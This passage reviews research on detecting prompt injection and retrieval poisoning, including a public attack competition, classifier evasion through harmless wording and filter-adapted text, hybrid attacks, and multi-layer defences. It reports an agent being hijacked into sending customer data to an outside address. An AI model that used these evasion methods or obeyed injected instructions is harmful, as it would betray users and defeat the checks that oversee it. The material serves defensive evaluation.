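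### The LLMail-Inject competition

Developers who attack their own detectors have limited time and perhaps limited motivation. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited the public to attack TaskTracker and several other defences, and offered prizes. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people registered and made 461,640 submissions.

Each submission was an email to a user with an AI assistant. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant's context, avoid detection, and make the assistant send a message with the right recipient and content. In two of the four levels, a search system selected the emails, so the attacker's email had to rank highly enough to be included. The hardest objective, in level 4, was to leak a figure from another email.

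The organisers told participants how each defence worked and, after each submission, which of these steps had succeeded. Failed attempts carried no penalty. Participants could not see the assistant's reply, its system prompt or the exact name of its email tool. Few real attackers would get such detailed feedback, though someone with a copy of an open-weight detector could generate some of it privately.

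The table compares three detectors from the first phase. The judge is a language model prompted to flag injections. For the last column, the organisers ran the detectors on 1,000 real Enron emails, using the competition's thresholds.

| Detector | Teams that beat it (level 4, GPT-4o-mini) | Average submissions before a team's first success (all levels) | False positive rate on Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|
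| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker, on Phi-3 | 44% | 159 | 4.0% |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |

TaskTracker was harder to beat than the text classifier but easier than the judge. Its AUROC was above 0.99 in its developers' tests, yet 44% of the teams that tried this level beat it. For comparison, 53% of teams beat a defence that only marks the emails as data, and 17% beat all the defences at once.

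The number of submissions understates how hard the stronger detectors were to evade, because it counts only teams that eventually succeeded. It also varied widely between teams, with a standard deviation for TaskTracker of 518, more than three times the average, so some teams needed very few attempts while others needed thousands.

The results give some support to the argument that evading a detector makes an attack less effective. In the first phase, about 183,000 submissions triggered a detector, and 19% of them made the assistant call its email tool. Of the 180,000 that were retrieved without triggering one, 4% did. But evasion doesn't account for the whole gap. Some participants sent harmless emails to learn how the detectors responded, and the undetected group also includes every submission to the levels that had no detector and relied on marking the data, a method meant to prevent tool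 calls.

### TaskTracker on newer models

The second phase added versions of TaskTracker that ran on newer models, with probes trained on the same data as before. After the competition, the organisers ran each detector on the attacks from both phases that made the assistant call its email tool. They used strict thresholds that produced no false alarms on their own synthetic emails.

| Detector | Share of 25,323 first-phase attacks caught | Share of 3,688 second-phase attacks caught |
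|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60% | 43% |
| Text classifier, updated | 68% | 49% |
| TaskTracker, on Phi-3 | 76% | 90% |
| TaskTracker, on Phi-3.5 | 95% | 99% |
| TaskTracker, on Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% |
| Language-model judge | 99% | 97% |

Participants in the first phase faced only the Phi-3 version. The 95% and 88% for the newer versions therefore measure how well they catch attacks aimed at other defences, which is easier than catching attacks aimed at the newer versions themselves.

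The organisers' leaderboard from the second phase gives a better comparison, because participants could then attack all three versions directly. With an assistant built on Phi-3, 19 teams beat the Phi-3 version of TaskTracker, 16 beat the Phi-3.5 version and 13 beat the Phi-4 version. With GPT-4o-mini, the counts were 5, 4 and 3. The newer versions were harder to bypass, but the difference was much smaller than in the replay. The leaderboard doesn't show how many teams tried each version, and differences this small could arise if a few teams ran out of time.

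The text classifiers caught a smaller share of attacks in the second phase, while TaskTracker caught a larger share. Participants may have moved away from wording that the text classifiers recognised, and this wording may have mattered less to the model's activations. But the organisers changed several defences between the phases and dropped two of the four levels, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The Phi-4 version of TaskTracker wrongly flagged 5.7% of the Enron emails at the competition's threshold, compared with 4.0% for the Phi-3 version.

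### Instructions in harmless wording

An attack can also evade a detector without being adapted to it, because the detector's training data contained nothing like it. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this on three public text classifiers: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. The test distinguished injections by whether their wording was harmful (such as a scam) or harmless (such as an unwanted request to translate the answer), and by whether the instruction stood alone or inside a document.

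A harmlessly worded instruction inside a document is still an injection, but all three classifiers gave such cases an average attack probability close to zero. They seem to have learned to detect harmful content more than misplaced instructions.

| Text classifier | Average score | Attacks missed, threshold set on short prompts | Attacks missed, threshold set on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.070 | 69% | 99% |
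| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 0.005 | 69% | 96% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 0.003 | 97% | 100% |

The thresholds in the third column, which flag 1% of harmless short prompts, were also close to zero (0.004 to 0.028), so the low averages alone do not prove that the classifiers missed the attacks. Biswas measured the miss rates separately, on 150 injections from the BIPIA benchmark. At its third-column threshold, ProtectAI-v2 also flagged 40% of harmless documents. If an operator resets the threshold to flag only 1% of those documents, the classifiers miss nearly all the injections (last column).

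Changing the classifiers' thresholds would not have helped much, because their AUROCs on these attacks were only 0.42 to 0.63. A general-purpose Qwen model that Biswas prompted to act as a judge missed 81% of the attacks at its preset threshold, but its AUROC was 0.91, so a better threshold could have caught many of those it missed.

The surrounding document was part of the reason ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions low scores. Their average score was 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside a document. Biswas tested whether the added length explained the drop. The score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction and 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless filler, so the drop came from the coherent text rather than its length.

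These injections had not been adapted to the classifiers. On two small Qwen models, the ones that the two larger classifiers missed worked about as often (38% to 44%) as the ones they caught (37% to 46%). When Biswas adapted 91 injections to these classifiers, the share that ProtectAI-v2 missed rose from 65% to 87%, and the share that the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed rose from 59% to 99%. But the injections' success rate fell from 38% to 20% when adapted to ProtectAI-v2 and to 15% when adapted to Prompt-Guard-2, and only about one in six both evaded the classifier and worked.

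In the larger set of original injections, 29% already evaded ProtectAI-v2 and worked against the same Qwen model. For Prompt-Guard-2, the figure was 23%. This adaptation therefore left the attacker worse off on average. A more capable attacker could keep only the versions that still work, and Biswas treats one in six as a lower bound.

Biswas did not test activation probes. TaskTracker was trained on harmless injected tasks, so harmless wording alone should be less of a problem for it. A probe trained only on malicious injections could share the weakness of the text classifiers.

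### Attacks on web agents without instructions

Some attacks contain no explicit instruction. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 991 malicious texts from published attacks on agents that browse the web, and 390 of them had no such instruction. These included misleading image captions and form fields designed to collect personal details. The benchmark's five text detectors together caught 17 of the 390, or about 4%. Such texts resemble poisoned facts more than injections, because they mislead the agent about the page instead of telling it what to do.

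When a text did contain an instruction, detection depended heavily on the attack. The best text detector caught every instruction in one set of page elements but only 1% of those in pop-up windows, where other text obscured the instruction. Detectors that examined screenshots had different weaknesses. GPT-4o, prompted to look for injections in the screenshots, caught 75% of the pop-ups and 78% of the page elements.

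One of the text detectors, a small classifier trained on embeddings, is the closest in design to an activation probe. After training on general injections, it caught none of the web attacks. When Liu and colleagues retrained it on one kind of web attack, it caught 90% of new examples of that kind but still none of the other kinds.

Liu and colleagues also reworded the instructions in 84 malicious posts by hand, and the share caught by a GPT-4o text detector fell from 70% to 36%. The 70% figure is uncertain because the main results give 61% for the same detector and attack. The researchers did not measure whether the reworded posts still worked on an agent, so the test does not show that an attack can avoid detection and still succeed.

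The benchmark's harmless texts come from the same four categories as its attacks, which include comments and emails, but Chen and colleagues point out that it has no matched pairs of attacked and clean pages. A detector could therefore reach a high detection rate by picking up some difference between the harmless texts and the attacks other than the attack itself. This is less of a concern for the low rates, because a detector that misses an attack is not benefiting from such a difference.

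### Why hybrid inputs might be harder to detect

The web attacks evaded a detector by lacking the one property it measured. A hybrid input, such as one that combines a false fact with an instruction, might evade several detectors by having only a little of the property each one measures. If two manipulations each contribute part of the effect, neither has to be as strong as it would alone, and each may leave a weaker trace.

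Suppose three detectors measure the concentration of attention, the presence of an instruction and the similarity of the retrieved passages. Each expresses its score in standard deviations above the average for ordinary text and raises an alarm at 3. An injection that scores 4 for the instruction and 0 on the other two triggers an alarm, but a hybrid attack that scores 2 on all three does not. However, if the three scores vary independently in ordinary text, their sum has a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.73, so the hybrid's total of 6 is about 3.5 standard deviations above average.

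A hybrid could also be easier to detect than either part alone, because adding a conspicuous command to a poisoned passage gives an instruction detector something to find. The argument for hybrids holds only if the attacker can weaken each part and still get the intended effect from the combination.

*PIDP-Attack* (2026) shows that false facts and instructions can reinforce each other. The attack plants passages and adds an instruction to the user's question, which requires more access than planting passages alone. Across eight models and three question sets, it succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG in 18 of 24 combinations and equally often in the other six. The largest gain was from 80% to 96%. The instruction alone never succeeded on Natural Questions or MS-MARCO, and succeeded at most 22% of the time on HotpotQA. Some models outside this comparison resisted the combined attack better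 than they resisted PoisonedRAG.

The comparison slightly favours the combined attack, which aimed for the same false answer throughout a question set, while PoisonedRAG had a different target for each question. More importantly, the experiment measured success, not detection, and neither part of the attack was weak. The planted passages filled most of the five retrieval slots, and the paper recommends monitoring questions for unusual additions. In a further test, two planted passages were enough for over 95% success on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which suggests that the poisoned part can shrink without much loss. On MS-MARCO, a single passage succeeded only about 30% of the time.

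There appears to be no direct test of hybrid inputs against an activation detector for poisoned retrieval, so the claim that hybrids would evade such detectors is inferred from how the detectors work. RevPRAG, for instance, labels a case by its nearest known example, and its examples came from attacks that planted false statements. An attack that relied partly on an instruction could be nearer to either class.

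The outcome also depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it discards the whole document, detecting either the instruction or the false fact in a hybrid stops the attack, but if it removes only the instruction, the false fact stays in the context.

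## Tests of detectors that combine signals

A system can run several detectors on the same question and combine their results. This helps more when the detectors miss different attacks. In published tests, combined defences range from near-complete success to no protection.

### How errors combine

Suppose a system raises an alarm when either of two detectors fires. An attack escapes only if both miss it:

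share of attacks missed = *m*₁ · P(detector 2 misses | detector 1 misses)

where *m*₁ is the miss rate of detector 1. Let each detector miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, detector 2 also misses 10% of the attacks that get past detector 1, so the pair misses 1%. If it misses 70% of them, the pair misses 7%, which is not much better than one detector alone.

Flagging a case when either detector fires also raises more false alarms than using one detector. If each detector independently flags 1% of harmless cases, together they flag 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. Requiring both to fire cuts false alarms to 0.01%, but lets through any attack that either detector misses. The table applies both rules to 100,000 answers, of which 100 are poisoned. It assumes that false alarms are independent throughout, and its column for overlapping misses uses the 70% figure.

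| Alarm rule | Attacks caught, independent misses | Attacks caught, overlapping misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90 | 90 | 999 |
| Either detector fires | 99 | 93 | 1,988 |
| Both detectors fire | 81 | 87 | 10 |

When two detectors miss many of the same attacks, the "either" rule, which needs only one alarm, catches fewer attacks than it would if their misses overlapped less. The "both" rule, which needs two alarms, catches more, because fewer attacks set off only one detector.

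A fair test of the "either" rule compares the pair with a single detector that raises as many false alarms as the pair does. If an operator lowers detector 1's threshold until it flags 2% of harmless cases, and it then catches 93 attacks by itself, adding a second detector with overlapping misses brings no benefit.

These calculations treat miss rates as fixed. An attacker who adapts to one detector raises its miss rate and may raise the other's too. However, when Wen, Liu and colleagues adapted attacks to a one-layer probe, those attacks hardly affected a text classifier.

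### TriShieldRAG against fixed and adapted attacks

Mohanty and colleagues designed TriShieldRAG so that a planted document would have to pass three checks:

- A text filter scores each document for repetitive wording and for patterns typical of planted text. It blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more.
- A trust score ranks the retrieved documents by their source, their consistency with one another and their relevance to the question. It drops those below 0.35.
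- A vote puts the question and the remaining documents to three models: Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2. If too few of them agree, the system removes the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and holds one more vote.

The researchers first used the original PoisonedRAG texts. For each of 100 questions, they planted five texts and retrieved five documents. They then made a minimal adaptation of the attack to the text filter, without optimisation or access to the retriever.

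| Attack success | Natural Questions, fixed attack | Natural Questions, adapted attack | HotpotQA, fixed attack | HotpotQA, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
| TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

Against the fixed attack, the text filter blocked the poison on 99 of the 100 Natural Questions items, which left almost nothing for the trust score and the vote to stop. A single indicator inside the filter accounted for these blocks. Every original text scored exactly 0.500, the lowest score that leads to a block. After the adaptation, the filter blocked none of the 500 texts.

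On Natural Questions, adapting the attack reduced its success rate from 79% to 56% when there was no defence, but raised it from 1% to 62% against TriShieldRAG.

The gap between 62% and 56% suggests that the defence did harm, and it is larger than the variation between the four repeated trials (standard deviations of 0.8 and 2.5 percentage points). However, all the trials used the same 100 questions, and on HotpotQA the gap was one point in the other direction. The safer conclusion is that the trust score and the vote gave no protection.

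One planned part of the text filter, which compares a document's embedding with the rest of the store, was inactive in these tests. The complete filter might have caught some of the adapted texts.

### Why the trust score and the vote failed too

The trust score and the vote both depend on the retrieved documents as a group. The formula for trust is

trust = 0.45 · source + 0.35 · consistency + 0.20 · relevance

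where consistency is the share of a document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents. Texts that a model writes to support one false claim share much of their vocabulary, so several of them together look consistent.

Suppose a planted text has a consistency of 0.95 and a relevance of 0.9, while a clean document has 0.5 and 0.6. In the experiments, planted texts carried a label that marked them as poisoned, which lowered their source score from the usual 0.5 to 0.1. The planted text still scores higher. Its weighted source, consistency and relevance scores add up to 0.045 + 0.333 + 0.18 = 0.56, compared with 0.225 + 0.175 + 0.12 = 0.52 for the clean document. A real attacker's documents would not carry that label, so the source score was more helpful to the defence in these tests than it would be in practice.

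Mohanty and colleagues expected planted texts to look more consistent than clean ones only when they made up over half of the retrieved set. They measured the threshold at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. One planted text among five is 20%, just below the Natural Questions threshold, so on that dataset the consistency signal is nearly useless against one planted text and misleading against two.

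The vote failed because all three models answered from the same documents. To measure this, the researchers bypassed retrieval and chose how many of the five documents were adapted texts.

| Planted texts among five | Attack success | Average agreement between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

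Agreement was highest when every document was planted and almost every answer was wrong. But it was nearly as high with no planted text, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that agreement is anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement reflects whether the documents are consistent with one another, which they are when all of them are clean or all of them are poisoned.

The paper also attributes the apparent harm on Natural Questions to the second round of voting. When the models disagreed, the system removed the least trusted documents, which by then could be the clean ones. The controlled test gives this explanation little support. The second round discarded a clean document on 11 of 100 questions with no planted text, but on none when three or more of the five documents were planted.

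The models did not always make the same errors. On several questions, Claude answered correctly or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

### Three filters and reworded poison

Two unrelated defences are named RAGuard. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier one, which retrieves 15 texts instead of five, removes suspicious ones, and passes the best five that remain to the generator. With 15 candidates, five planted texts make up at most a third of them.

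To find suspicious texts, this RAGuard splits each one into two parts and measures the perplexity of each. It removes the text if any of three filters fires:

- The difference between the two perplexities is unusually large in either direction.
- The higher of the two is unusually high.
- The text is unusually similar to the question.

The thresholds come from 1,000 random texts in the store. Each filter treats the most extreme 2.5% of values as abnormal, except that the filter on the difference does so for 2.5% in each direction.

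Cheng and colleagues tested the filters on PoisonedRAG texts, on versions that GPT-4 had reworded to resemble ordinary writing, and on versions that people had reworded.

| Question set | Original poison missed | GPT-4 versions missed | Human versions missed | Clean texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.8–9.7% |
| MS-MARCO | 7.6% | 6.7% | 0.8% | 3.9–6.8% |
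| HotpotQA | 5.9% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 9.4–10.0% |

The system answered at least 97% of the questions correctly in all of these tests. This is much better than TriShieldRAG's result, but the attacks were less demanding. The rewording aimed for a natural style and did not use the filters' scores. The human versions were easier to detect than the original poison on all three question sets, so they hardly count as successful adaptations. By contrast, Mohanty and colleagues measured their adapted attack only after confirming that every text evaded the filter.

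Cheng and colleagues also derive a mathematical guarantee by multiplying the three filters' miss rates, as in the independent case above. But the filters are unlikely to miss texts independently, since two of them use the same pair of perplexities. If both parts of a planted text have ordinary perplexity, those two filters will both miss it.

The published results for individual filters conflict, so they don't show how much the filters overlap. On MS-MARCO, the two perplexity filters alone caught 65% of the poisoned texts and the similarity filter alone caught 20%. All three together could catch at most 85%, but the reported figure is 92%. On Natural Questions, a version with two of the three filters removed 40% of clean texts, while the full system removed 2.8%. Adding a filter cannot reduce the number of texts removed, so these results cannot all come from the same thresholds.

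### A hardened retriever and a document-removal test

The other RAGuard looks for documents that change the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, first train the retriever on rewritten, false versions of real documents. Training pushes the similarity between a question and the true document at least 0.2 above its similarity to the false version. The system then retrieves five documents and generates six answers, one from all five and one with each document left out in turn. Document *i* gets the score

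*A*ᵢ = (1 − *s*ᵢ) + 0.5 · max(0, Δ*H*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without document *i*, and Δ*H*ᵢ is the drop in the model's uncertainty when that document is absent. The system discards the document with the highest score and answers again.

In the mountain example, suppose one of the five passages names Fuji and the model answers "Fuji". Without that passage, the model answers "Everest", the similarity between the two answers is 0.4, and uncertainty falls by 0.3. The passage scores 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Leaving out any other passage changes nothing, so the others score about zero.

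Kumar and colleagues tested the defence on Natural Questions with 10% and 30% of the examples poisoned. The removal test reduced attack success to zero in every case. However, even without the defence, attacks on a dense retriever with ordinary training succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time across poisoning levels from 5% to 30%. Each condition had between 33 and 190 questions on which an attack was possible, and each ran only once. With no successes in 100 questions, the true rate could still be about 3%.

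The retriever training contributed little to security. It lowered attack success from 10.1% to 7.2% at 10% poisoning, but raised it from 6.1% to 9.1% at 5% poisoning. The removal test reduced attack success to zero without the retriever training. The trained retriever found the right document more often, for 32% of questions instead of 26%. However, there is no evidence in these results that combining it with the removal test resists attacks better than the removal test alone.

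Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal test can fail. If two of the five passages name Fuji, leaving out either one still produces "Fuji", so neither gets a high score. In the main experiments, they planted at most one document among the five, which did not test this case. The released code can repeat the removal step to break up such groups, but the paper reports no results for it. They also did not test the defence on PoisonedRAG, which normally plants five texts that agree.

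Like the Attention-Variance Filter, the removal test can discard a harmless document that contains the one fact needed for the answer. At 30% poisoning, the removal test reduced the share of questions with the right document among the five documents from 32% to 27%. It also requires six model calls per question.

### Keyword search combined with vector search

Kumar and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain. With no defence, the attacks almost never succeeded against BM25, but it found the right document for only 7% of questions.

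Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether combining the two kinds of search keeps the resistance without losing the accuracy. Each document's score is

score = α · *v* + (1 − α) · *b*

where *v* is its embedding similarity to the question and *b* is its BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attack planted two documents that work as a pair, so Thornton counted how often both ranked in the top five. On about 68,000 posts from a security forum, this happened in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) with embeddings alone and in none with the combined search. Thornton did not measure how the combination affected the retrieval of useful documents.

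Thornton then fitted attacks to both kinds of search at once. The last column in the table counts an attack only if its documents also stayed out of the results for at least 70% of harmless questions, because documents that appear for many questions are easier to notice.

| Attack | Search | Both documents retrieved | Both retrieved, and seldom for harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Embeddings only | 38% | 6% |
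| Original | Combined, all three settings | 0% | 0% |
| Fitted to both | Combined, α = 0.7 | 100% | 20% |
| Fitted to both | Combined, α = 0.5 | 100% | 36% |
| Fitted to both | Combined, α = 0.3 | 100% | 44% |

Thornton's summary compares the 38% and 0% from one measure with the 20% to 44% from the other. On each measure, the fitted attacks did better against the combined search than the original attacks did against embeddings.

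These results do not show that combining the searches made matters worse, because Thornton never ran the fitted attacks against embeddings alone and ran them on a sample of 2,000 posts, where a planted document has far fewer competitors for the top five places. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, even the original attacks got both documents retrieved every time, with or without keyword search. The smaller store may therefore explain part of the jump to 100%, and the fall to 0% may be specific to the forum.

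The paper recommends giving keywords at least half the weight (α ≤ 0.5), but its results don't support this. Setting α = 0.7 stopped the original attacks equally well and let through the fewest fitted attacks. However, each setting was tested on only 25 fitted attacks, so the difference between 20% and 44% could be due to chance.

Keyword and embedding scores are different measurements, but both rise as a document becomes more similar to the question, so a document can score highly on both.

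### Measurements with less in common

Detectors with different formulas can fail together if they depend on the same property of the text. Xu and colleagues found that many defences rely on the text being abnormal. A passage that reads like its neighbours could therefore evade a perplexity filter, an outlier detector and a pattern filter at once.

Normal text also differs from store to store. Thornton's detector for unusual keywords had an F1 score of 0.40 on Wikipedia but 0.01 on the security forum, where words such as "bypass" and "injection" are ordinary.

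RobustRAG, which Mohanty and colleagues consider better founded than their own defence, has the generator answer from each passage alone and then combines the answers. If two of ten passages name Fuji, they cannot affect the answers from the other eight, whereas in TriShieldRAG they could influence all three votes. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that isolating the documents makes the answers more independent than using models from different companies does. Isolation also makes it possible to prove a limit on how many poisoned passages the system can tolerate.

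Isolation does not help when planted passages outnumber clean ones. Cheng and colleagues tested RobustRAG against PoisonedRAG with five texts planted per question. RobustRAG answered 53% to 63% of questions correctly, and the undefended system answered none correctly. They were comparing RobustRAG with their own method, so they may not have used its best settings. Answering from each passage separately also suits questions that one passage can answer. A model that has to compare two directors' dates of birth may need two passages at once.

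Provenance, the record of where a document came from, does not depend on how the text reads. TriShieldRAG gave it the largest weight in the trust score, but the experiments assumed that the system could recognise the attacker's documents. An attacker who posts through an ordinary source would avoid the provenance penalty. Mohanty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, cryptographic proof of a document's source and a limit on how many retrieved documents may come from the same source.

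Mohanty and colleagues describe RAGShield, a system for detecting when insiders alter a figure in a genuine document, such as by changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. Such an edit barely changes the document's embedding, so RAGShield checks the figure against several other sources.

An agent's actions after it processes a document are another source of evidence. DriftNet, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained on agents' logs, uses four measurements at each step to track whether an action involves an email address or link outside the user's known contacts. In one run, a banking agent retrieved a notice that asked it to send customer data to an outside address for "verification". The measurements were all zero at that step and rose at the next, when the agent added the address as a beneficiary.

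DriftNet caught 98.5% of 775 hijacked runs and flagged 2.9% of 204 harmless runs with suspicious-looking content. A simple classifier that used six counts, such as the number of outside recipients, caught 58% of the hijacked runs. The difference was greatest when the agent obeyed the injection for only one or two steps and then returned to the user's task. DriftNet caught 99% of those runs, and the simple classifier caught 11%. When the agent acted on the injection several steps after encountering it, DriftNet caught 93% and the simple classifier 17%.

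These results come from artificial data generated entirely by one model, Llama-3.3-70B. A lookup that used only the fictional user and organisation in each run classified 86% of runs correctly. DriftNet cannot use this pattern through its four contact measurements, but it can through its embeddings of the logged text. That text includes the tool results, which contain the injected text, so DriftNet is not fully independent of a detector that examines the text. Its evaluation did not include adaptive attacks.

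### Deployed cascades

Companies that run agents combine detectors partly to save computation. Kale and Vishwanath describe the usual arrangement, in which a fast filter screens every tool result and passes only what it flags to a slower check, such as a second language model that takes about a second per item. They report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products. In systems that screen for other risks, placing probes in front of larger classifiers has cut computing costs more than tenfold.

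A cascade follows the "both" rule, because it stops an attack only if the probe flags it and the slower check agrees. In the example at the start of this section, it would catch 81 to 87 of 100 attacks, fewer than the probe alone, but would remove almost all the false alarms. An attack that evades the probe never reaches the slower check, so improving that check would not help catch it. The operator can lower the probe's threshold so that fewer attacks get past it, but the slower check then has to run more often.

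Auto Mode, a safeguard in Anthropic products such as Claude Cowork, follows the "either" rule. According to The Decoder, one layer scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes them, and another blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. With Auto Mode on, no browser injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5. Without it, the success rate was 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5.

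The Decoder writes that an attacker has to beat both layers independently. The two rates for Opus 5 measure only the layers' combined effect, not how often both miss the same attack. There is reason to expect less overlap than in TriShieldRAG, because an injection has to produce a harmful action to succeed, however it is worded, and the second layer can check that action directly. A false telephone number in an answer involves no such action, so the second layer would have nothing to block.
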